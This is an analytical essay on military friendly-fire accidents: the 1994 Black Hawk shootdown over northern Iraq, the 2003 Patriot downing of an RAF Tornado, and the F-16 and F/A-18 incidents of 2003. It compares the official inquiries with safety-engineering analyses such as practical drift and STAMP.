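GAO collected evidence about the pilots that the board had not considered. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots prepared to attack an Iraqi aircraft that they believed was inside the no-fly zone. The Airborne Command Element on duty overheard them, realized the aircraft was outside the zone, and suspected a trap. He told them to stop. They ignored several calls and turned back only after he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. That evening, several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player".

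The director of air operations backed him. At the next meeting of squadron representatives, the director told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final and that pilots had to follow the Airspace Control Order. The board never learned of this instruction. The wingman on 14 April commanded the F-15 squadron, but GAO could not establish that he had attended the meeting. Officials said the incident and the instruction were well known among the operation's fighter pilots.

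The two encounters show how much the safeguard depended on the officer's initiative. In the first, probably on 7 April, the officer stepped in without waiting for the pilots to consult him, because he had worked out where the target was. In the second, on 14 April, the officer on duty waited to be consulted, and he testified that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly.

The F-15 pilots had no need to hurry. The helicopters were flying slowly southeast, away from the security zone that protected the Kurds. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled, and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel. The F-15 squadron's operations officer thought the pilots had been too hasty. The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass", though he had been comfortable with the decision at the time.

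The F-15 pilots' motive is less certain. The general commanding the whole operation blamed rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter shootdown and all of those over Bosnia. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, so the F-15 pilots could have lost their chance if they had called the chain of command. But the general was an active F-16 pilot, and the Air Force had disciplined him over the shootdown, so his view of the F-15 pilots' motives may be biased.

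GAO's evidence makes the pilots look worse, but it also undermines the claim that there was no larger problem. Even if the two pilots were undisciplined, their commanders had already seen signs of the same problem in other F-15 crews. Near collisions, unsafe refuelling and unsafe takeoffs had led them to call a safety meeting about six weeks before the shootdown. The general had also repeatedly asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff. The commander of the 17th Air Force told him he could not spare one, but the Air Force found one after the shootdown.

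### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had himself been a victim of friendly fire. In his book *Friendly Fire*, he examined the shootdown at the level of individuals, groups and organisations, then proposed a mechanism connecting the three levels. He called it practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

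In rough outline, this explanation holds that planners write rules for an operation in which any unit may have to rely on any other. In daily work the units rarely meet, so some of the rules take effort and seem to achieve nothing. Each unit finds shortcuts that suit its own work. No accident follows, and newcomers learn the shortcuts as normal practice. Then an unusual situation makes the units depend on each other, and each acts as if the others were still following the written rules.

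Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The Airspace Control Order kept fighters above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400 feet, so their crews seldom had to deal with each other. AWACS crews had got used to leaving helicopters with the en route controller. The Black Hawk crews used code names to report their destinations, but at the later court-martial the defence could not find one AWACS crew member at the home base who had ever used them. The Airborne Command Element testified that the AWACS tracked the Army helicopters "only as a courtesy".

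Two instructors were aboard the AWACS to explain how things were really done, because it was the crew's first day in the operation. One was on a break in the galley, and the other was asleep in the rest area. Yet their advice might not have helped, because the instructors were also passing on the drift away from written procedure. Another controller testified that one of them had already briefed the crew about helicopters in the zone: "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

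Practical drift also explains how a good safety record could hide the danger. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. Black Hawks had often flown as deep into the zone as Irbil during those three years, so leaving them with the en route controller had been risky on many earlier days. Nobody noticed because no fighter crew had yet mistaken them for Iraqis and fired.

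Snook's publisher summarises his conclusion as a "normal accident in a highly reliable organization", a phrase that joins two schools of thought. Normal accident theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with complicated interactions and little slack. Researchers on high-reliability organisations study groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, that do dangerous work with very few accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) argues that both approaches use ambiguous concepts and confuse reliability with safety. The Black Hawks' IFF code illustrates the difference between reliability and safety, because the crews reliably set the code in their orders but that code was wrong.

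That example is also a problem for practical drift, because the crews were following the procedure they had. Their use of the en route radio frequency was not drift either, because staff had described it as a safety measure. In a third case, the rule was that no allied aircraft could enter the zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters had an official exemption because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. In all three cases, one part of the organisation made a decision and failed to pass it to another.

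The AWACS crew's treatment of helicopters was drift only if it departed from the written rules, and accounts of those rules conflict. The en route controller testified that handover procedures applied only to fighters, and that crews had "no set procedures" for helicopters. Joan Piper, whose daughter was one of the officers killed, wrote that the AWACS manual required crews to record a helicopter's position every two minutes over Iraq. Practice had moved far from the rule if Piper is right, but if the controller is right, the crews were filling a gap left by their superiors.

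Snook also gave more local causes, some of which Leveson rejects in *Engineering a Safer World*. A faulty console had made the en route controller move from his usual seat beside the zone controller, and Snook thought this had stopped them from sharing information. Leveson replies that en route controllers did not hand over helicopters even when the two sat together, and that this one did not know where the Black Hawks were. Her reply is convincing about the formal handover but less convincing about conversation. If the en route controller had heard his neighbour discussing an unknown contact, he could have mentioned that two Black Hawks had left Zakhu, even without knowing their position.

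The practical drift explanation implies that commanders should compare what crews do with what the rules require before an accident happens. Where the two differ, commanders can enforce the rule or rewrite it, but they also need to tell every other unit that relies on it.

### A failure of control

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, start from what should have prevented the shootdown and ask why it did not. They use a method called STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that accident models should go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. STAMP has three main ideas:

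- **Safety constraints** are conditions that must hold if the system is to be safe. For the pilots, one was that they must not fire on friendly aircraft. For their commanders, one was that Army and Air Force procedures must be consistent.
- **The control structure** is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that enforces the constraints. Orders and information go down it, and feedback about what is happening comes back up.
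- **A process model** is a controller's picture of whatever it controls. In a person it is a mental model, and in software it is stored data and assumptions. A controller with a wrong picture can give a harmful command while doing its job exactly as designed.

The analyst identifies the hazard and the constraints, then draws the control structure. The analyst works up from the bottom, asking at each level which control was missing or unsafe, what the controller believed, and why feedback did not correct that belief.

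In this case the bottom level gives a limited answer. Apart from the IFF, the equipment worked as intended, but radios and codes that worked separately did not work together. The wrong beliefs were mostly higher up:

| Who | What they believed | What was true | Why the belief survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | No friendly aircraft were in the zone | Two Black Hawks had entered about an hour earlier | The briefings and radio checks did not mention them |
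| Black Hawk crews | The AWACS was tracking them to Irbil | The controller did not know where they were going | Nobody told them he had not understood |
| Air surveillance officer | Her section was responsible only south of the 36th parallel | Regulations made it responsible for unknown aircraft throughout the zone | Other controllers assumed she was covering the zone |
| Commander of the operation | Every squadron received the helicopter schedules | The F-15 squadron did not | He attended the F-16 squadron's briefings |

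The commander had tried to observe operations himself. He often flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks and thought the AWACS was monitoring them well. He also flew with an F-16 squadron and saw the helicopter schedules at its briefings. He assumed that a procedure supplied them to everyone, but that squadron had them only because its leader had made a point of getting them. There was no formal audit that could have revealed the mistake, and his own visits kept being to units that received the information.

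Another gap dated from September 1991, when the US commander in Europe reorganised the operation. Most of the work on the ground was over, so he withdrew many of the ground forces and enlarged the air component. The change removed the post responsible for coordinating the Army's headquarters at Zakhu with the Air Force staff, and nobody took over its duties. Officers began revising the operation's plan that year, but in 1994 the accident board found no evidence that they had finished. By then no one from the helicopter detachment had attended the Air Force's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

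Leveson and colleagues call this asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The F-15s' new radios and the second IFF code are other examples. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so it covers cases that practical drift does not.

*Engineering a Safer World* adds that accidents are common where two controllers share a task or their areas meet. Helicopters near the edge of the zone were at such a boundary, and each AWACS controller could reasonably think someone else was watching them. The Army controlled the helicopters' operations and the Air Force controlled the fighters, and their chains of command met only at the commander of the whole operation. A disagreement about procedure between an Army pilot and an AWACS controller therefore had to be taken far up the chain of command to reach anyone with authority over both.

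This analysis implies repairs such as a permanent liaison officer, written assignment of responsibility for every aircraft at every point in its flight, and regular checks that each order or exemption has reached everyone it affects. Such a check could have found the missing IFF code by comparing two copies of the same daily order.

STAMP explains more of the evidence than the other accounts, partly because it includes almost everything. It has no single "root cause" and no measure of which flaw contributed most, so a commander with money for three repairs would need another way to choose them. The analysts also wrote down the constraints after they knew which ones had failed. It is easy to say after the accident that someone should have compared the two orders, but it would have been much harder to pick out that comparison beforehand from hundreds of possible checks.

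Leveson's method also could not recover facts that investigators had missed. She worked from the board's report, GAO's review, and the books by Snook and Piper. She lists possible explanations for why the lead pilot acted so fast and says there is no way to choose between them. *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, by Ladkin and Stuphorn, applies a rival method, Why-Because Analysis, starting from the executive summary of the board's report. If the two methods agreed, each would only partly confirm the other, since both depend on what the board wrote down.

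### Individual responsibility and the disciplinary outcome

At a congressional hearing in 1995, victims' relatives raised concerns about the F-15 pilots' discipline and haste. One objection to Snook's and Leveson's accounts is that they make such conduct look like a product of circumstances. If everyone behaved as the organisation had taught them to, nobody seems to be at fault.

An investigator can explain why the lead pilot expected to see Iraqi helicopters and still hold that he should have looked again. The pilot had a rule to follow and enough time to follow it. The abolition of the liaison post did not prevent him from calling the Airborne Command Element. *Engineering a Safer World* makes these points at length and lists more of his unsafe decisions than the board did.

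The objection has more force when these accounts are used to avoid blame. *Engineering a Safer World* observes that the more one knows about an accident, the harder it is to find one person responsible, and a senior officer could cite that in self-defense. But an analysis of every level also identifies what senior officers failed to do, which an account limited to two crews omits.

The military justice system examined individuals one at a time. The Air Force investigated 14 officers, and GAO gives the results:

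| Outcome | Officers |
|---|---|
| Court-martial, ending in acquittal | 1 |
| Non-judicial punishment, a letter of reprimand | 1 |
| Administrative letter of reprimand, admonition or counselling | 9 |
| No adverse action | 3 |

Only the AWACS senior director stood trial. The charge was dereliction of duty, although Leveson's accounts call it negligent homicide. Investigators did bring negligent homicide charges against the F-15 wingman, but the Air Force dropped them and gave him a letter of reprimand. The lead pilot also received one.

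The legal reasoning shows how responsibility can end up with no one. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The officer who examined the case against the wingman reasoned that if the lead pilot had announced the attack first, the wingman no longer had a duty to identify the helicopters himself. Both arguments may be legally sound, but the first is poor safety reasoning because the AWACS crew were there partly to prevent that mistake.

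In August 1995, six days after the congressional hearing, the Air Force Chief of Staff took further action after finding that some officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. He added critical letters to the records of seven, barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years, and barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the earlier cases, but the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had decided them.

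Punishment may make the next pilot more likely to report an unknown aircraft, but it would not have given the officer receiving the report the Black Hawks' location. GAO itself thought it was hard to predict whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome on 14 April.

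## The Tornado shot down as a missile, March 2003

Like the Black Hawks and the F-15s, the aircraft and the missile battery in this case belonged to chains of command that met only at the top. *Combat Identification* (2002), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, had placed the greatest risk of fratricide "at the interfaces between the environments", meaning land, sea and air. A year later, during the invasion of Iraq, a British jet controlled by the air headquarters in Saudi Arabia flew into range of an American Patriot battery that belonged to the land commander in Kuwait.

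The jet was ZG710, a Royal Air Force Tornado flown by Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, with Flight Lieutenant David Williams as navigator. It was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a raid on Baghdad. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to FlightGlobal (2004), they had successfully engaged one the day before and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

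A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track, got no reply, and fired from about 25 kilometres away. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both of its crew instantly. Sources give two dates because it was 23:48 GMT on 22 March but 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army. It had the jet's wreckage and data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence summary of its report lists eight contributory factors:

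1. Patriot's criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile
2. The rules of engagement for such missiles
3. Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
4. The battery's autonomous operation, without its normal links to other units
5. Patriot IFF procedures
6. The state of the Tornado's IFF
7. Aircraft routing and airspace control
8. Orders and instructions

### How a descending jet matched the criteria for a missile

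Patriot's stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began descending towards Ali Al Salem. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the aircraft was descending rapidly from 23,000 feet.

McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), suggests that the criteria were so broad because the Army stations Patriot all over the world and it has to recognise many missiles that fly in different ways. Narrow criteria could miss an unfamiliar missile, which might then destroy the battery. But the Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

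The Times notes that Iraqi forces fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, and that Iraq's air force never took part. The battery's crew could not have known this in the first days of the invasion. But the Board's argument doesn't depend on that knowledge, because before the war planners could have compared the criteria with what they already knew about Iraq's weapons.

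The lack of an IFF reply also contributed to the Tornado's classification as a missile. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The broad criteria were therefore acceptable only while friendly transponders worked. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's engagement criteria.

With enough flights, an aircraft with a dead transponder will probably descend in a way that matches the criteria for a missile, even if that combination is unlikely. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). If one sortie in a hundred descended near a battery in a way that matched the criteria, and one in a hundred had a transponder that had failed unnoticed, about four sorties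 would have met both conditions. The real rates are unknown, but a safeguard that fails once in ten thousand flights is not obviously good enough for a war of that size.

Once the system had labelled the Tornado a missile, the crew were also allowed to fire at it. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, the battery was under "weapons tight", an order that lets a crew engage only targets identified as hostile. This order offers little protection when the identification is wrong. The crew's rules allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the Board found these rules "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

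This part of the case suggests that responsibility lies more with the people who wrote and configured the software than with the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents, includes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns among its four cases.

### The minute before firing

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board thought that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

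Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had no way to know that the symbol was about to change. But the urgency came largely from the label. Believing that a missile was about to hit them, the crew had to act at once, which left little time to question the label. If they had suspected that the track was an aircraft, they would have had a reason to keep watching.

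Sources give different timings. The Times says the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. That would require a speed of about 960 miles an hour, which is faster than sound and unlikely for a jet descending to land. The Cove says three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. Both figures could be right if the longer one includes the Patriot missile's flight and some time before the crew began to decide. If the symbol was on the screen for most of those three minutes, the crew had more than a minute to examine the track.

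The Patriot crew checked IFF before firing, which The Cove describes as a repeat interrogation. Repeating the query can get a reply after a brief interruption, but not from a dead transponder. The computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, so a second failure to reply was not independent evidence for that label, just as the F-15 pilots' repeated reports all relied on one incomplete schedule.

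The crew's training did not prepare them for this situation. The Board called them fully trained but said their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal calls them "newly trained" and The Times "inexperienced", which is consistent with the Board's account. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper on air defence in the war, found that Patriot units were less able to carry out their missions because they focused on a standard set of qualification tests.

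### Two separate IFF failures

Ground crew checked Mode 4 of the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, and it worked. They did not check the other modes because their procedures did not require it. On the way home, the navigator checked that the IFF switches were in the right positions.

The Board nevertheless found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any interrogation during the mission. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), based partly on an RAF briefing, says that various radar units that had tracked the raid later reported that the transponder had not worked after take-off. If so, several crews could have found the fault while the Tornado was still in the air, but no warning reached the Tornado's two-man crew.

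The Board considered a failed power supply the most likely explanation. Investigators discovered that some power failures would not show up in the cockpit. According to The Times, a warning light should have come on, but the power failure had disabled that too. The Board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, either by accident or on purpose.

Checking the switches could not have revealed this fault, because a switch position shows only how the crew have set the equipment. Confirming that the equipment is working as set requires someone else to receive its reply.

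An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile, was supposed to provide one such outside check. It regularly interrogated aircraft as they left, and it logged no fault for ZG710. The transponder may have answered and failed soon afterwards. Alternatively, McCarthy suggests, the unit's own equipment may have been faulty, or its crew may not have interrogated the Tornado or may have overlooked the missing reply. When a log records only faults, readers cannot tell a successful check from one that never took place.

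The second failure was at the battery, whose crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement.

UPI also says that Patriot should have picked up the Tornado's Mode 1 signal, but whether there was a signal to pick up depends on what had failed in the jet. The modes normally share a transponder, so if the whole unit had lost power, it would not have replied in Mode 1 either, even if the Patriot battery had the right codes. If only the encrypted mode had failed, a Mode 1 reply might have saved the crew. A complete failure is more likely, because UPI describes one and there is no evidence of any reply during the mission.

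The missing codes may therefore have made no difference to ZG710, but without them the battery depended on Mode 4 to recognise every other aircraft that came near it. McCarthy notes that a valid reply in one mode and none in another can be ambiguous, so even a Mode 1 reply would not have settled every case.

### The missing communications equipment

The battery had been in Kuwait for only a month, according to UPI, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters.

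The missing data link to the battalion may explain why the codes were not loaded. McCarthy says the link normally carries the information needed to set up a battery. Without it, the crew would have had to get the codes elsewhere and enter them by hand. The Board said only that the missing connections might have contributed to the difficulty in receiving the codes.

The same shortage cut the crew off from the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought that with that picture they would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF signal. The Cove gives two clues that might have helped them and did not depend on ZG710's transponder. The other jet in the pair had working IFF, and both jets were following the published rules for that airspace. A controller who had followed ZG710 back from Iraq could also have labelled its track "friend" without any reply from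 it.

The shared picture was probably the most valuable of the battery's missing safeguards that night, because it could have worked despite the Tornado's fault. The Mode 1 codes might have depended on the broken transponder. The battery was supposed to have several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, but one delayed shipment had weakened two of them.

A voice call would probably not have been an adequate substitute. McCarthy argues that the relay was too slow for the crew to ask the battalion about a track and get an answer before they had to decide. He infers this from the arrangement, not from measured delays, but a conversation through a second battery would take much of a minute. The crew needed the information on their screens before the symbol appeared.

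Commanders had reason to use the battery before its equipment arrived. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at Kuwait, and keeping the battery out of action would have exposed the ground troops it was mainly there to protect. But commanders could have let it operate under tighter rules in the meantime. The Cove recommends changing the rules of engagement whenever a battery works in isolation, which would sacrifice less protection than switching it off.

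The problem went beyond one late shipment. The 2003 U.S. Army paper called long-range communications equipment a "major shortfall" in Patriot brigades. It also said that units had worked out "on the fly" how to combine Patriot with other battalions and weapons.

### A safe route that crossed a missile battery's range

ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem. The Board found that whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or the arcs their missiles could cover. Considering these might have put the Tornado on a different route.

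The headquarters had officers responsible for preventing this. The air operations centre was responsible for coordinating the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander held operational command of the Army's ground-based air defence. Liaison teams worked at both headquarters and at the local US Air Force control centre. The Board still found "a breakdown in planning and communication". Unlike in northern Iraq, where a reorganisation had removed the post linking the Army and the Air Force, the liaison posts existed, but the information was still missing from the procedures that pilots used.

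Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could not help Main and Williams because they did not know that theirs had failed. The Board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading, so a cockpit warning might not have saved the crew unless those instructions had also been clear.

Neither crew appears to have broken a rule. The Tornado crew flew the approved approach with their switches set correctly, and the Patriot crew fired under approved rules at a track that their system had labelled a missile. The F-15 pilots in 1994, by contrast, did not report an unidentified aircraft as they were required to. Stricter obedience would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the approach procedure and the firing rules were unsafe together.

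### Where the British and American findings differ

UPI reports that the allies at first blamed each other. Both countries' conclusions became public in May 2004. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported the findings of US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war. Central Command said a transponder failure had caused Patriot to misidentify the jet, and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

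Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. He listed the failed IFF, the wide classification criteria and the weak rules of engagement among the contributory factors.

These accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over which condition to call the cause. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but tighter criteria for classifying a target as a missile might also have prevented it, even with the transponder not working. Central Command's version treats the Tornado's transponder failure as the cause and takes for granted how Patriot responded to an aircraft that sent no reply.

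Better equipment for the RAF would solve a transponder problem, but if Patriot's classification criteria are at fault, every friendly aircraft near a battery is at risk whenever its IFF fails. The British account is more useful because it identifies this wider risk. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, whom new RAF transponders could not have protected.

The British investigation took 12 months, although the Ministry aimed to finish such inquiries within 14 weeks. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, published by the House of Commons in 2007, gives two reasons for the delay. The Board was waiting for a study of the jet's IFF by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and it had trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

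At an inquest in October 2006, the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable". BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that he criticised the decision to place an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path and said its crew was inadequately trained. The Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'* adds that he blamed "glaring failures" for the aircraft being labelled a missile. His view is closer to the Board's than to Central Command's.

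### McCarthy's analysis of the command structure

McCarthy, whose thesis Leveson supervised, applied STAMP, the method she and her colleagues had used to analyze the Black Hawk shootdown. He identified three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range of a missile system, the system failed to identify it as friendly, and the system engaged it. Commanders could not remove the first hazard because the battery and the jet both had to be in the area. Better routes could reduce it, but most of the protection had to come from controlling the other two.

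He then examined what each level had failed to control, from the battery and the aircraft up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. The table lists the parts of his analysis that add most to the Board's.

| Level | Weakness McCarthy identified | Change he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Mode 4 was its only working means of identifying a friend | Set conditions for autonomous operation, such as having every IFF mode working |
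| Battalion headquarters | It did not tell the battery to narrow its missile criteria | Send such instructions by another route when the data link is down |
| RAF air wing | Nobody acted on the missing IFF replies during the flight | Interrogate aircraft at each handover and tell the crew if they fail |
| Air and land commands | Approach procedures ignored the missile batteries | Use safe-passage corridors and coordinate the IFF codes |
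| Combined headquarters | Its rules allowed incomplete IFF checks | Have someone independent verify the codes |

The last proposal addresses a weakness in ordinary testing. McCarthy assumes that the ground crew who load a set of codes into an aircraft also use that set to test it. Such a test can show that the transponder works, but not that the codes are correct. Wrong codes were probably not the problem with ZG710. An independent check would have been more useful in northern Iraq, where the Army and the Air Force had different versions of the same order.

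His proposal for the battalion would have been harder to carry out. He argues that headquarters could have passed narrower criteria by voice to the battery's crew, who could then have typed them in. But the U.S. Army paper of 2003 described general knowledge of Patriot's setup data and its effect on the air battle as "minimal". Crews who understood these settings so poorly might have introduced new errors. Specialists would have needed to prepare and test the changes before the war.

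McCarthy also wanted crews to learn to classify tracks independently of the computer and overrule it when it was wrong. This might have helped, since the Board criticised the lack of training on false alarms. But a person looking at the same radar data, with up to 50 tracks and about a minute to decide, is not a very independent check. Training would help more if the crew had information the computer had not used, such as the expected return times of friendly aircraft.

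The thesis took its information about the shootdown from the Ministry's summary and a US Defense Department review of Patriot, so it does not independently confirm the Board's findings, and its explanations of why people acted as they did are partly guesswork. Even the battery's location is uncertain, since McCarthy places it near Camp Doha and The Times puts it on the border between Kuwait and Iraq. The thesis is most useful for showing that the Board's separate factors had common origins, especially the missing data link.

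### The recommended repairs

The Board made 12 recommendations. Those in the public summary include more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the report, added three of his own:

- After take-off, every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and response with a control authority.
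- Engineers should modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning comes on in every failure mode.
- The services should re-examine their doctrine to improve liaison and airspace coordination at the combined air operations centre.

The first two work best together. A check after take-off would catch a transponder that failed early, as UPI's account suggests this one did, and a reliable warning would catch one that failed later in the flight. Commanders in northern Iraq had introduced a similar check after the 1994 shootdown, but coalition aircraft entered the 2003 war without a general requirement for one.

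The RAF also sped up the replacement of its IFF equipment. UPI reported that 40 Tornado GR4s and 27 Tornado F3 fighters would get the new system by the end of 2004, and all RAF aircraft by 2007.

The Board could not order changes to an American weapon. Five of its eight factors concerned Patriot, but its published recommendations about the American side were modest. The Board recommended that the Ministry send the full report to the two US investigation boards and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

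In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced software changes to improve how Patriot identified, classified and correlated airborne objects. It also described adding satellite radio at battalion level to improve the connection with higher headquarters. The radio link would give the battalion a better picture of the airspace, but a battery still waiting for its own communications equipment would need another way to receive that picture.

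## An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar and Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18, March and April 2003

Within about two days of the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one and fired at it. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18C back to his aircraft carrier. Two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed.

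### What the F-16 pilot could check

The F-16 was about 30 miles south of Najaf when its equipment warned the pilot that a radar was targeting it. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, the pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system and fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, in self-defence. It damaged the Patriot battery's radar but hurt nobody. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, saw a white flash and thought Iraqi mortars were attacking. CBS dates the attack to 25 March, but US Central Command's first statement, in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, puts it on Monday, which was 24 March.

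An American anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery shortly after a Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado because they feared an attack by that kind of missile.

A radar warning receiver detects the radar beams that hit an aircraft and compares them with stored signals to identify the type of radar. No published account explains whether this pilot's display labelled the radar as Iraqi, Patriot or unknown. The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar was a Patriot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

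The pilot could have asked an AWACS crew whose radar it was. Trench Art, drawing on a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, describes other allied pilots who made frantic calls to the AWACS to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. Those pilots had evidently recognised or guessed that the radar was friendly. But a call takes time, and a pilot who believes a missile may be coming has a strong reason to shoot first. The pilot couldn't use IFF to identify the radar, because it only let the battery query the aircraft.

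There was also a precedent for firing. In November 1996 two F-16 pilots over southern Iraq launched the same type of missile after their instruments indicated that Iraqi radar was tracking them. Kozaryn (1996) reported in *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes* that Pentagon officials said the pilots had acted appropriately. A missile radar on Iraqi soil in 1996 was presumably Iraqi. By late March 2003 Patriot batteries were following the army into Iraq, so the same warning was much weaker evidence of an enemy.

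The battery had also made a mistake. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic so that they could take cover, and that the radar identified the F-16 as an enemy. Nobody was at the controls to correct it. A Central Command spokesman said at the time that everyone involved had "executed according to their training", which, if true, means the training on both sides needed changing.

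Some pilots were not sorry about the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar. According to Trench Art, an F-16 pilot said, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." By then, some allied aircrews feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile system.

### How three crews came to see a missile

White shared this fear. In his last email home, he described the air routes that were supposed to keep pilots clear of the Patriot batteries. UPI reported in April 2003 that, after the Tornado's loss, a British commander had assured his crews that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". Riggs, who was travelling with a Patriot battalion, saw no change in its rules. The battalion was on "weapons free", the loosest setting, which lets crews fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

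Just after midnight on 2 April, White and his squadron commander were flying back to the USS Kitty Hawk in two F/A-18s. Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* give this sequence from it:

1. A Patriot battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the command post for the batteries.
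2. The centre designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front line, detected the jet and also judged it to be a missile. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were protecting.
4. The reports made operators at both batteries and the centre "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".
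5. The centre ordered the forward battery to launch status, and two Patriot missiles took off.

White saw the launches, reported them by radio and turned to escape, but the missiles followed him. According to UPI, he died six seconds after his radio call. His squadron commander returned safely.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gave a fuller account ten months before the summary came out. Riggs had left the forward battery, Echo, before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed Army sources. They told him that Echo's display showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. They said the symbol indicated that several Patriot batteries were tracking the missile, and that the coordination centre then confirmed it.

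Riggs's account and the summary agree on the main events, which makes both somewhat more credible, though Riggs and the investigators may have relied on the same witnesses.

### An order to get ready, and the procedures the crews violated

According to The Washington Post, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But in the wording NBC quotes from the summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles "were launched". This wording fits Riggs's explanation that an officer at the centre told Echo to bring its launchers up to operate, which began a sequence that ended in an automatic launch.

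If Riggs is right, an order to get ready became an order to fire because the system already had a missile on its display. The officer may have understood and intended this, since everyone believed impact was seconds away, but the published accounts don't settle the question. Either way, the order's effect depended on the state of the system, which the order did not mention.

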